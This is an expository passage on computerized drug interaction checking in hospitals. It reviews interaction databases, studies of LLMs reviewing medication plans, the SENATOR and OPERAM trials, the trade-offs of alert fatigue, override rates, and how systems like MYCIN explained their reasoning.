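Given twelve medicines, an interaction checker looks up all 66 pairs, as thoroughly at the end of a night shift as at the start. Its results depend on the table of interactions it uses.

Those tables differ widely. Yuan and colleagues cite a comparison of three commercial databases in which as few as 5% of the interacting pairs appeared in all three. The number of warnings about serious interactions ranged from 25 to 145 per 1,000 prescriptions, so a hospital could get almost six times as many just by changing supplier. Programs also miss interactions that experts agree on. Abougalambou and Alenezi cite an older test by Saverno and colleagues, in which pharmacy software failed to detect about one in seven clinically significant interactions. The worst program missed 77%.

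Even a complete table of drug pairs would leave out much of what determines a patient's risk. Spanakis, De Pauw and colleagues argue in *Closing the loop* (2026) that existing checkers often fail to account for cumulative risk, poor organ function, age and other illnesses. An interaction rated "moderate" may become important in a frail patient who has several other moderate interactions and clears drugs slowly. Patients also take herbal products and over-the-counter medicines and skip some of their prescribed ones, so the record may list a drug that a patient stopped taking months ago and omit the ibuprofen she takes every day.

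A computer can run through 4,083 combinations almost instantly, but a table of drug pairs has no entries for the 4,017 that contain three or more drugs, and researchers have never studied most of them. This weakens the advocate's claim that an expert system can weigh all the interactions that a doctor can't. The system's advantage over a doctor is much smaller in weighing interactions than in searching for them.

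One partial solution is for the software to store what each drug does as well as which drugs it interacts with. It could then report that four of a patient's twelve medicines cause drowsiness, or that three strain the kidneys, even if nobody has studied that exact combination. Such a report would give the clinician a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't measure the risk. Spanakis and colleagues point out that an interaction that is likely given how the drugs work may be irrelevant in one patient and serious in another. They propose software that learns which interactions matter from how clinicians respond to its warnings, but their article doesn't test such a system.

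### What LLMs add

An LLM can read about a patient's kidneys, falls and other illnesses in the notes, so in principle it can supply some of what a table of drug pairs lacks. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLMs by having them write medication plans for seven made-up intensive-care patients. Seven specialist pharmacists reviewed every plan. They found at least one life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their reviews for the best model and 57.1% for the worst. One plan included more than eight times the usual volume of a concentrated salt solution. But the models dated from 2023, and writing a plan from scratch is harder than checking one, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current LLM would do as a checker.

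A study from Singapore, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), comes closer to the arrangement a hospital might use. Ong, Jin and colleagues put 91 medication errors into 40 made-up cases from 16 specialties. The cases had a median of 12 medicines, as many as the advocate's patient takes. The errors included wrong doses, drugs unsuitable for the patient and significant interactions. An expert panel judged that 29 of the 91 could cause serious harm. Six pharmacists, four of them junior, reviewed cases with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024.

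The pharmacists found 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with the LLM. The LLM alone had found 51% when the researchers were choosing between models. The pharmacists and LLM together found the most errors, but the differences between the three arrangements weren't statistically significant (p = 0.38). If all three were equally good, differences at least this large would turn up by chance about 38% of the time. The pharmacists' gain of 15 percentage points with the LLM may be real, but six pharmacists and 40 cases are too few to tell.

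The pharmacists also seem to have filtered out many of the LLM's false alarms. Only 35% of the problems the LLM reported when working alone were planted errors, compared with 57% of those the team reported. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the LLM alone caught 52%. The team caught 66%, about 1.5 times the share that pharmacists caught unaided, but still missed about a third.

However, the LLM seems to have made the pharmacists worse at catching wrong doses. They caught 52% of these errors on their own and 43% with its help. Ong and colleagues note that recommended doses vary between regions and institutions, and that the model was trained on general text rather than curated, up-to-date dosing guidelines. Across all types of error, the model found 49% with reference documents and 51% without them, although the documents had helped some of the weaker models. The nine-point drop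 could be chance, as could the overall gain. But dosing errors were among the three most common kinds in the cases, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a team that does better overall also does better on doses.

Ong and colleagues found no significant link between case complexity and accuracy in any of the three arrangements. This does not conflict much with Weideman's results, which might suggest that pharmacists would do worse on more complex cases. Nearly all the Singapore cases already involved many drugs, and Weideman's subjects lost most of their accuracy between two drugs and eight, but only another three points between eight and sixteen.

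The study didn't compare the LLM with an ordinary interaction checker. It reports the overall share of errors found but no separate result for three-drug interactions.

### Software-supported reviews in real hospitals

Finding more errors on paper is useful only if somebody changes the prescriptions and patients do better as a result. Two large European trials tested whether this happens with software based on STOPP/START, a pair of checklists for older patients. STOPP lists drugs a doctor should consider stopping, such as a sleeping pill taken for more than four weeks, and START lists drugs a patient probably needs but isn't getting.

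In the SENATOR trial, the software's advice went straight to the doctors on the ward. *The effect of SENATOR*, the trial's protocol, describes software that applied the STOPP/START criteria and highlighted interactions between drugs and between drugs and diseases. Its report went into the patient's medical record, and the doctors could choose whether to follow it. The trial enrolled 1,537 older patients in six hospitals. They took an average of about nine medicines a day. The doctors carried out only about 15% of the recommendations. Within 14 days, 24.5% of the patients in the software group and 24.8% of those in the control group had an adverse drug reaction (harm from a medicine at a normal dose).

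Doctors were probably right to ignore some of the other 85% of the advice. Stopping a sleeping pill, for example, may be good advice in general, but not for someone who is acutely ill and could suffer withdrawal. Doctors told the researchers that much of the advice had little relevance to a patient with a serious acute illness. The trial therefore can't show whether the advice would have helped if somebody had first removed the unsuitable parts.

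*Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021) included that step. The trial randomized 2,008 patients in four hospitals in four countries, grouped by their hospital doctor. The patients were at least 70 years old, had three or more chronic conditions and took a median of nine drugs. In the intervention group, a research doctor and a pharmacist interviewed each patient about the medicines they actually took. They entered these into the software with the patient's diagnoses and laboratory results, and turned its output into recommendations. They then discussed the recommendations with the hospital doctor and the patient, and sent a report to the patient's general practitioner (GP). This took an average of 97 minutes per patient.

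Of the patients who received the review, 86% had at least one recommendation. Patients had an average of 2.75 recommendations, of which 1.16 (about 42%) were in effect two months later, compared with 15% in SENATOR. Blum and colleagues think direct contact with the doctors may have contributed to the higher rate. The two trials also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Yet patients did no better on the main outcome. Over the following year, 21.9% of the intervention group and 22.4% of the control group had a hospital admission caused mainly or largely by their medicines. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of first admission in the two groups, was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.17). The trial was designed to detect a 30% reduction. This result makes a reduction that large unlikely, but a 10% reduction or a 10% increase remains possible.

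Blum and colleagues conclude that the review reduced inappropriate prescribing but not admissions. The claim about prescribing is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on the recommendations that doctors put into effect in the intervention group, and doctors in the control group were changing prescriptions too. After two months, 41.8% of the intervention group and 42.1% of the control group were taking a drug they didn't need. Clinically significant interactions remained in 55.5% and 58.3% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most natural explanation for the lack of effect on admissions is that the two groups ended up with nearly the same prescriptions.

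The kind of advice may also have mattered. The most common recommendation, 36% of the total, was to stop a drug the patient had no evidence-based reason to take. Others concerned vitamin D, or laxatives for patients on opioids, and following them is unlikely to keep many people out of hospital. An ACE inhibitor for heart failure or coronary disease could do so, but patients started one in only 24% of the cases where the team recommended it. Deciding which medicines the patient still needs may be a larger part of the work than checking for interactions, the problem that makes polypharmacy look like a job for a computer.

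*Prevention of Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospitalised Older Patients* (2016) reports a trial with a better result, in which a pharmacist carried out a structured review with the help of software. Adverse drug reactions occurred in 13.9% of reviewed patients and 20.7% of controls, so about one patient avoided a reaction for every 15 reviewed. The trial had roughly 740 patients, fewer than half as many as either of the others, and found no significant difference in deaths or length of stay. Together with SENATOR, it makes a fair case for putting a pharmacist between the software and the doctor, though OPERAM shows that this isn't enough by itself, since it had a pharmacist too.

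None of these trials tested the software alone, and in OPERAM and the 2016 trial the control group had neither the software nor the extra review. The trials therefore can't separate the software's effect from what the pharmacist would have achieved with a printed checklist and the same time.

### Who should do what

It makes sense for the software to do the searching. It should collect the medicines from every available record, check every pair and the known dangerous groups of three, and add up the drugs that share an effect. It should also list every drug that has no matching diagnosis, since this was the most common finding in OPERAM. For a patient on twelve medicines, the list could easily reach thirty items. A doctor who received each item as a separate warning would soon dismiss them all, so the list should go to a pharmacist first.

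The pharmacist's first job is to find out what the patient actually takes. In the example of the woman with the sore knee, the record shows only the ACE inhibitor and the diuretic, so the software can't warn about her kidneys until somebody asks about painkillers and enters the ibuprofen. The pharmacist then removes the warnings that don't apply to this patient and combines those that belong together. Two mild warnings about ibuprofen, one for each blood-pressure drug, become one serious warning about taking all three drugs. Given the Singapore results, the pharmacist should check doses against the hospital's own guidelines rather than rely on an LLM. She also can't assume the software's list is complete.

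The doctor and the patient decide what to change. They could replace the ibuprofen with another painkiller, or change a blood-pressure drug and test her kidneys soon afterwards. If she can't walk to the shops without ibuprofen, she may accept some risk to keep it, and neither the software nor the pharmacist can make that choice for her. The same is true of most advice to stop a drug, because the patient has to live with whatever the drug was controlling.

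A full review takes 97 minutes, so a doctor and a pharmacist working together full-time could review only four or five patients a day, and a hospital has to choose which patients get one. The number of medicines is an obvious starting point, but a patient who takes six medicines and has failing kidneys may need a full review more than a patient who takes ten and has healthy kidneys.

Someone also has to follow up on the medication changes after the patient goes home. In OPERAM, some patients wanted to talk to their GP before changing anything, but the GPs had only a written report and no direct contact with the review team. Blum and colleagues describe a Danish trial of 1,499 hospital patients with polypharmacy that added motivational interviews with the patients and follow-up calls to their care providers outside the hospital. The rate of readmission for any reason within 180 days was 25%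 lower than with usual care (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.90). Drug-related readmissions fell by a similar amount, but the trial was too small to tell whether that drop was due to chance.

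## Warning about dangerous drug combinations without being ignored

Few hospitals can give every patient a full medication review, and doctors usually prescribe without a pharmacist beside them. Hospitals therefore also set their prescribing software to warn doctors about dangerous combinations as they prescribe. These warnings protect patients only if someone acts on them, and doctors dismiss most of them.

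### From the order to the warning

Suppose a doctor orders a thirteenth medicine for a patient who already takes twelve. The software checks its table of interactions for the new drug paired with each medicine on the patient's list. When it finds a match, it reads the severity grade and checks whether the hospital has chosen to show warnings of that grade. If so, a warning window opens, and the doctor cancels the order, changes it or overrides the warning.

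Mistakes can happen at each step. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors who switched a patient from one anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) to another got a warning about giving both, because the software still counted the old one as active. The software also warned about combining simvastatin with drugs that slow its breakdown, often without checking whether the dose was high enough to be a problem under the guidelines.

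A hospital has to decide which drug pairs need a warning and how forceful each warning should be. *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) reports on a workshop where European researchers discussed three grades: combinations that doctors should never prescribe, those that are acceptable under certain conditions, and those where the benefit may outweigh the harm. The software could interrupt the doctor for the most serious grade and show the others less obtrusively. Timing also involves a compromise. An early warning saves the doctor from filling in an order she will have to cancel, but the software may need the dose and route to tell whether the warning applies.

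The hospital also decides how hard a warning is to override. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes a soft stop, which only displays a warning, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. A nearly hard stop blocks the order unless the doctor goes through a deliberately inconvenient process to confirm that the patient needs both drugs.

Warnings can go to pharmacists or nurses instead of doctors. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review, describes a study by Humphries and colleagues in which pharmacists got warnings about eight pairs of interacting drugs. The rate at which patients received both drugs of a pair fell by 31%, from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions. The comparison was with the month before the warnings began, so other changes may have contributed. Coleman and colleagues mention a proposal to send warnings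 to nurses when the interaction depends on timing. For example, antacids reduce the absorption of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and the nurse can avoid this by giving the two drugs a few hours apart.

### Why a less sensitive system can prevent more harm

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because most earlier ones were irrelevant. It is hard to avoid when dangerous orders are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 orders create a dangerous combination. A system with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity catches 19 of the 20, but it also raises false warnings for 196 (20%) of the 980 safe orders, so only about 9% of its warnings are correct.

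A more selective system has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It misses three more dangerous orders, but 45% of its warnings are true. In the table, the share of true warnings that doctors act on is an assumption, chosen to show how fatigue could reverse the ranking of the two systems.

| | Sensitive system | Selective system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 95% and 80% | 80% and 98% |
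| True warnings | 19 | 16 |
| False warnings | 196 | about 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 45% |
| True warnings that doctors act on (assumed) | 30% | 70% |
| Dangerous orders changed | about 6 | about 11 |

The calculation behind the last row is:

dangerous orders changed = dangerous orders × sensitivity × share of true warnings acted on

The selective system therefore prevents more harm if doctors act on its true warnings more than 1.19 times as often as they act on the sensitive system's (95 ÷ 80). If they act on 30% of the sensitive system's true warnings, they need to act on only 36% of the selective system's. But if they already act on more than 84% of the sensitive system's true warnings, the selective system can't prevent more harm even if they act on every true warning it gives. A hospital should find out how its doctors currently respond to warnings before it gives up any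 sensitivity.

The calculation also treats all dangerous orders as equally bad. If the four that the selective system misses include a lethal drug pair, having fewer warnings was not worth it. The hospital should therefore cut warnings by removing the least important pairs rather than by lowering sensitivity for all pairs.

Alerts may also need a minimum sensitivity to be useful. Coleman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which they present as research from other industries, of experiments in which people used imperfect automatic alerts to detect signals. When the alerts' sensitivity fell below about 70%, people did worse than with no alerts. The 95% confidence interval for that threshold ran from 56% to 84%, so even the selective system's 80% isn't clearly above it.

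As in the Shanghai pharmacy study, positive predictive value also falls when problems are rarer. If only 2 of the 1,000 orders were dangerous, the selective system's positive predictive value would drop from 45% to 7%. A figure from a vendor's test hospital may therefore not hold on a ward where doctors already avoid most dangerous pairs.

### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

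The share of warnings that clinicians override ranges from 49% to 96% in studies cited by *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019). In intensive care units, clinicians override about 90% of interaction warnings, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate, according to *Arzneimittelinteraktionen bei kritisch Kranken* (Bellmann and Weiler, 2024), a German-language review of drug interactions in critically ill patients.

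The two figures come from the same Boston hospital, but from different years and different software. The 84% is from *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), which covered 47,449 overridden warnings from 2009 to 2011, when the hospital still used software it had built itself. Reviewers applied preset criteria to a random sample and judged overrides appropriate for 84% of interaction warnings, 94% of allergy warnings, 57% of warnings about drugs that are risky in old age, and 27% of warnings about drugs that are risky with poor kidney function.

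The 90% figure comes from six of the hospital's ICUs in 2016 and 2017, after the hospital had moved to a commercial system. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 warnings of all kinds and 91.9% of the interaction warnings. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% of them appropriate, which is close to the older figure.

A high share of appropriate overrides may only mean that most of the warnings were useless, not that doctors read them and mostly decided well. A doctor who dismissed all 215 of the sensitive system's warnings without reading them would be right 196 times, or 91%.

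Doctors can also ignore many useful warnings even when most of their overrides are appropriate. If they override 90% of interaction warnings and 84% of those overrides are appropriate, then out of every 100 warnings they wrongly override about 14 and act on 10. Even if all 10 deserved action, doctors would have ignored 14 of the 24 warnings that did, which is more than half. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different systems.

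The warnings did contain some useful information. In the 2016–17 data, patients who received the drug after an inappropriate override had 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 overrides, compared with 2.7 after an appropriate one. The reviewers who looked for harm didn't know which overrides their colleagues had judged appropriate. But most of these events were less dramatic than the term "adverse drug event" suggests. The drug was only a possible cause of 52 of the 56 events, and 36 of the 56 were a lengthened QT interval, an electrocardiogram change that raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm.

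One event was fatal. A patient whose QT interval was already very long was taking ritonavir, an HIV drug, and had been given quetiapine for agitation. A clinician overrode a warning about adding trazodone to ritonavir. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the override might have contributed but couldn't be sure.

Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared the hospital's own system with the commercial one and found far more warnings and overrides under the commercial one. They found no harm among 43 overridden warnings about contraindicated pairs. That is mildly reassuring, but with so small a sample, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7%.

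### A warning that was almost impossible to override

If doctors override too many warnings, a hospital can make overriding harder. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 and published the trial in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes what happened.

Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors went ahead anyway. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to either the usual phone calls or a nearly hard stop.

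The new warning labeled the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first. If the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, the clinician had to call the pharmacy or enter in the warning window that it was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weakened immunity. Clinicians used that exemption for only seven warnings.

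The researchers counted a case as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 warnings in the nearly hard-stop group, and in 13.5% of the 148 cases in the control group, where the software silently recorded when it would have warned. Strom and Schinnar describe the first group as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians reordered in 43% of cases with the warning and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half. The 194 warnings concerned only 52 patients, so the 57% isn't the share of patients whom the warning protected. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

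The trial ended early because four patients in the nearly hard stop group didn't get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, another waited three days for warfarin, and a third waited one day for warfarin. The fourth was critically ill and didn't get the antibiotic as a preventive, even though the warning had an exemption for one preventive use. The researchers found no sign that the delays had harmed anyone, but the university's ethics board considered them serious enough to stop the trial. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the new warning, because the warning seemed so certain to work.

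Four delays among 52 patients is about one in 13, which is a lot for a safety measure. Nobody can say whether the warning did more harm than good, because that would require a further review of records for bleeding in patients who received both drugs, as Strom and Schinnar point out. The wording was probably also a problem. It told clinicians what they couldn't do without naming another antibiotic or explaining how to give the two drugs together more safely, for instance with a lower dose of warfarin and more frequent clotting tests.

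According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some of them for good reason. A phone call is much easier to ignore than a blocked order, but it lets the pharmacist hear the doctor's reasons and suggest an alternative.

### Fewer warnings in nine Dutch units

A hospital can also remove the warnings that aren't worth reading. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) tested this in nine Dutch ICUs with 9,887 patients.

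The units' software used a national table of interactions that pharmacists originally developed for patients outside hospital. Many of its warnings are less useful in intensive care, where staff watch heart rhythm continuously and test blood often. According to the trial's protocol, a panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists would rate the drug pairs that were common or severe enough to consider. They would count a pair as relevant if doctors should always avoid it or it required monitoring beyond what every intensive care patient gets. The software would then stop warning about the pairs the panel rated irrelevant.

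The nine units switched to the new warnings one after another, in random order. In this stepped-wedge design, researchers compare patients treated before and after each switch, and use the units that haven't switched yet to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 afterwards, an unadjusted fall of 26%. After adjustment for differences between the units and their patients, the fall was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Bellmann and Weiler put the fall at 12% to 14%, and report that patients also spent less time in the ICU and that staff more often monitored the high-risk combinations properly.

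The result is consistent with alert fatigue, but it doesn't prove that doctors paid more attention because they saw fewer warnings. Four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the trial, so the new system gave them more. Under the protocol, every unit also received training and two reports comparing how often its patients and those in other units received interacting drugs, which could have changed prescribing on their own. The main outcome was the number of risky combinations, so the 12% fall doesn't measure how many patients avoided harm.

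Still, a hospital could copy this approach more safely than the Philadelphia one, because it leaves doctors free to prescribe. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers have published one list of drug pairs that should trigger a warning in ICUs and another of pairs that needn't. General wards should be cautious about using the second list, since some of those pairs may be harmless only with the constant monitoring of intensive care.

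The two trials are compatible because they tested different changes. The Philadelphia researchers made one warning much more forceful, and clinicians obeyed it even in some cases where they shouldn't have. The Dutch researchers left the decision to doctors and tried to make the warnings more worth their attention.

### Warnings only when the doctor asks

Doctors could avoid unwanted warnings altogether if the software checked for problems only when they asked. Tamblyn and colleagues compared this arrangement with automatic warnings in a randomized trial among family doctors in Quebec. Doctors in both groups could choose how severe a problem had to be before the software showed it.

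Doctors who had to request warnings rarely did, and saw fewer than 1% of the prescribing problems the software could have shown them. Doctors with automatic warnings saw about 10%. But doctors who requested warnings changed the prescription for about three quarters of the problems they saw, compared with about one in eight when the warnings were automatic. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 7 corrected problems per 1,000 with warnings on request and 12 per 1,000 with automatic ones. At the end of the study, the two groups had about the same overall rate of prescribing problems.

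Doctors paid attention to the answers they had asked for, but they didn't know when to ask, which is unsurprising because people miss many interactions unaided. Software that waits for questions can be a useful addition to automatic warnings, but it is a poor substitute for them with the most dangerous drug pairs.

Colin, Octaviany and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, included both the Tamblyn and the Strom trials in their initial pool of 12. In their analysis by type, electronic alerts barely changed the risk of a medication error (risk ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.01), while decision support reduced it by 20% (0.80, 0.75 to 0.86). This comparison offers little guidance on interaction warnings, because the figure for alerts rested on just one trial after the researchers excluded three trials as outliers,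 and the pool covered tasks as different as calculating insulin doses and prescribing anticoagulants.

### Choosing which warnings may interrupt

The simplest policy is to interrupt the doctor for every drug pair that the vendor's table grades as severe. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions*, give an idea of how many interruptions this would cause. They checked the drugs given during 1,170 ICU admissions in Shanghai against a widely used commercial table. They counted a pair as severe if the table advised doctors to consider changing the treatment or to avoid the combination.

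Patients received at least one severe drug pair in 66% of admissions, and there were 2,704 such pairs in total, or 2.3 per admission. The most common was butorphanol, an opioid painkiller, with the sedative dexmedetomidine. Both cause drowsiness, and together they can sedate a patient too deeply. But doctors often combine painkillers and sedatives deliberately, especially for patients on ventilators, and more than half of these patients needed a ventilator. Doctors who do this already know that the patient may become sleepy, so a warning about it gives them no new information.

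The severe pairs may still cause harm. Jiang and colleagues reviewed the records for 50 of them and found possible signs of trouble, such as heavy sedation or low blood pressure, around the same time in 32. They didn't assess whether the drugs were responsible, and very sick patients often have such signs anyway. In 29 of the 50 cases, staff recorded some response, such as closer monitoring or a lower dose.

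Whether a pair of drugs needs a warning can therefore depend on where it is prescribed. Coleman and colleagues give the example of a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) with an opioid. A warning about excessive sedation is pointless in an operating theatre, where the patient is under anaesthetic, but useful in a family doctor's practice, where the patient will go home and sleep unobserved. Coleman and colleagues are more cautious about letting each doctor switch warnings on and off, because a busy doctor could easily turn off the wrong one.

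A sensible starting point is to interrupt the doctor only for drug pairs that should nearly always lead to a different prescription or extra monitoring. Warnings that matter but can wait an hour can go to a pharmacist, and warnings about timing can go to a nurse. A nearly hard stop, which blocks the order unless a pharmacist releases it, should be reserved for very few combinations, if any, and used only where a pharmacist can be reached at any hour. The warning should also include a way to act on it. For example, a doctor who accepts the risk and chooses "will monitor" could get a prefilled order for the right blood test. In the Boston ICUs, "will monitor" was the most common reason clinicians gave for overriding interaction warnings, and the software did nothing to ensure that the monitoring happened.

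### Signs that the system is failing

The override rate is the easiest thing to measure, but it means little without knowing whether the overrides were appropriate. In Boston, only 27% of the overrides of kidney warnings in the hospital's own system were appropriate. Clinicians were mostly ignoring good advice, so that system needed warnings they would take more seriously. In the commercial system, clinicians overrode 97% of the kidney warnings, and reviewers judged a high share of these overrides appropriate. About half of the overrides they studied concerned potassium or magnesium, and many of the warnings were clinically insignificant, so this system needed fewer warnings.

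To tell these situations apart, a hospital has to review a sample of overrides for each type of warning. If nearly all the overrides are appropriate, it should narrow the warning or turn it off. If many are inappropriate, the warning is probably correct but badly worded, badly timed or shown among too many useless ones. Reviewers should also look at accepted warnings, since the Philadelphia trial showed that clinicians can follow a warning when they should override it. Delayed or missing treatment after a blocked order is a reason to change the warning at once.

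A sudden rise in warnings is another bad sign. After the Boston hospital changed systems, its warnings increased about fivefold, partly because it had lost years of local adjustments. A hospital should count warnings per 100 orders before and after every software update. It should also keep monitoring warnings after a successful launch, since the effect in Philadelphia began to fade within months. If clinicians close most warnings faster than anyone could read them, their content hardly matters.

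None of these checks can reveal a dangerous combination that never triggered a warning, because there is no override to review. To find those combinations, the hospital has to look at patients who had bleeding, kidney injury or other harm and ask whether the software should have warned beforehand. Coleman and colleagues note that deaths and length of stay are easy to count but depend on many things besides prescribing. A more practical measure, used in the Dutch protocol, is whether patients on a risky combination received the recommended blood test, electrocardiogram or dose change.

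### Using a language model as a filter

An LLM could also help reduce false warnings. An ordinary interaction checker could screen every pair of drugs, and the LLM could then read the patient's notes and hold back the warnings that don't apply. For example, it could hold back a warning about combining two anticoagulants when the doctor is replacing one with the other, or a warning about sedation when a patient on a ventilator is supposed to be asleep.

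Such a filter could in principle avoid the choice between the sensitive and the selective system. Suppose it removed 90% of the sensitive system's false warnings and 5% of its true ones. About 18 true warnings and 20 false ones would remain, compared with the selective system's 16 true warnings and roughly the same number of false ones. But if the filter removed 25% of the true warnings, only about 14 would remain. These percentages are assumptions, and a hospital would need to measure the actual ones before letting a model hide any warnings.

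The Shanghai and Singapore studies of LLMs in pharmacy tested models that looked for prescribing problems, not models that sorted an interaction checker's warnings. The Singapore results still give some reason for caution, because the model working alone missed almost half of the errors that could cause serious harm. Judging an existing warning may be easier than finding the problem from scratch, but the model must still recognize which dangers are serious.

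A hospital can test a filter without risk to patients by running it silently. Doctors continue to see every warning while the software records which ones the model would have hidden. Pharmacists who don't know the model's choices then judge a sample of both kinds. The sample should include extra hidden warnings, because missing a single lethal drug pair would outweigh removing dozens of false alarms. The test should also include a simple rule-based filter. For instance, the software could remove many of Boston's useless kidney warnings without a language model if it stopped warning about single doses of potassium or magnesium when a recent blood test was within a safe range.

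## Building a system that clinicians can question

A doctor who sees a drug interaction warning can usually only follow it or override it. With the "Explain" button and editable inputs proposed on LessWrong, she could also ask why the warning appeared, or whether it would still appear at half the dose. But the software needs different capabilities for each kind of question, and a program that answers one kind well may be unable to answer another.

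| Question | What the system needs in order to answer |
|---|---|
| Why this diagnosis? | A record of every step that led to the conclusion, in a form clinicians can read |
| Why not disease Y? | A list of the evidence that would support Y, and a record of what was missing, contradicted or never checked |
| What if this finding were different? | A way to rerun the whole calculation with one input changed |
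| What test next? | The likely results of each test, how far each result would shift the diagnosis, and the test's costs and risks |

A system can answer "why" and "why not" questions from a good record of its past reasoning. It has to run new calculations to answer "what if" and "what test next", because those questions are about a patient who differs slightly from the one in the record.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

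MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on serious bacterial infections, worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about the organism's identity. If one of those rules depended on an unknown fact, such as the organism's family, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules. When no rule could supply a fact, MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter it.

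Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show how a doctor could question this process. In their example, MYCIN has already asked fourteen questions and now asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A doctor who wonders why that matters can type WHY, and MYCIN displays its rule 037. In slightly plainer English, the rule is:

> If the organism is Gram-negative (it doesn't hold a standard violet stain), is rod-shaped, and can live with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

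MYCIN lists the first three conditions as already established, so the doctor can see that her answer will decide whether the rule applies. If she types WHY again, MYCIN shows the next level up, where it will use the family in rule 003 to identify the organism.

With HOW, she can trace the reasoning in the other direction. If she asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, she gets rule 027, which assigned a certainty of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the conclusion that the organism lives only without oxygen. If she asks how it established the Gram stain, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question she had answered. This is useful because it leads her to a fact that a person typed in, which is where she would find a mistake such as hiccups recorded as coughs.

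MYCIN could answer these questions because it kept a "history tree" of the consultation. For each goal, the tree recorded which rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded, and why any had failed. The program moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. The programmers also wrote every rule using a library of 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate even new rules into readable sentences.

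A "Why not?" question takes more work to answer. Suppose the doctor suspects *Neisseria*, the group of bacteria that causes gonorrhoea and one form of meningitis. MYCIN finds the rules that could have concluded *Neisseria* and reports why each one failed. Rule 009, for example, requires a Gram-negative organism that is round, and this one is a rod. *Explanation*, a set of notes on EMYCIN (the MYCIN software without its medical rules), gives a simple version of the procedure in which, for each rule, the program reports the first condition with a certainty below 0.2.

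A condition can fall below the 0.2 cut-off because the evidence contradicts it or because nobody has checked it, but only contradicting evidence gives a doctor reason to drop the disease. If the program has no rules about the disease, there is no failed condition to report. The answer to "why not Y?" should therefore state whether the program has evidence against Y, no evidence either way, or no rules about Y.

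Doctors could also misread MYCIN's numbers. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues describe, the certainties were 0.74 for *E. coli*, 0.70 for *Bacteroides*, 0.40 for *Klebsiella* and lower for five others. They add up to 2.51, so they can't be the probabilities of competing explanations. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that the organism was *E. coli*, the reply listed three rules and her own earlier answer, which named *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. If the reply had left out her answer, she might have taken MYCIN's conclusion as fully independent support for her own guess.

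MYCIN could display a rule but couldn't explain why it was sound. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules condense an underlying model of the disease, and that only this model can justify them. For example, a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight exists because the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. A doctor needs to know this reason to judge when to break the rule, such as when a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work.

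Scott and colleagues list nine kinds of question that such a system should ideally answer, and "what if?" isn't one of them. MYCIN also processed English crudely, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. An LLM interprets doctors' questions far better, and a hospital could use one only for that, with a more traceable program supplying the answers.

### A dialogue in numbers

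A system that uses probabilities can answer all four kinds of question by multiplying odds, as the early statistical programs did. Each finding multiplies the odds by a number called its likelihood ratio, which raises the odds if it is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1.

Suppose the software gives disease Y a probability of about 6%, and the doctor expected a higher figure. She asks why it is so low, then what would happen if the symptom were an error in the record. Finally, she asks about a further test.

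| Step | Ratio applied | Odds of Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with this complaint | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
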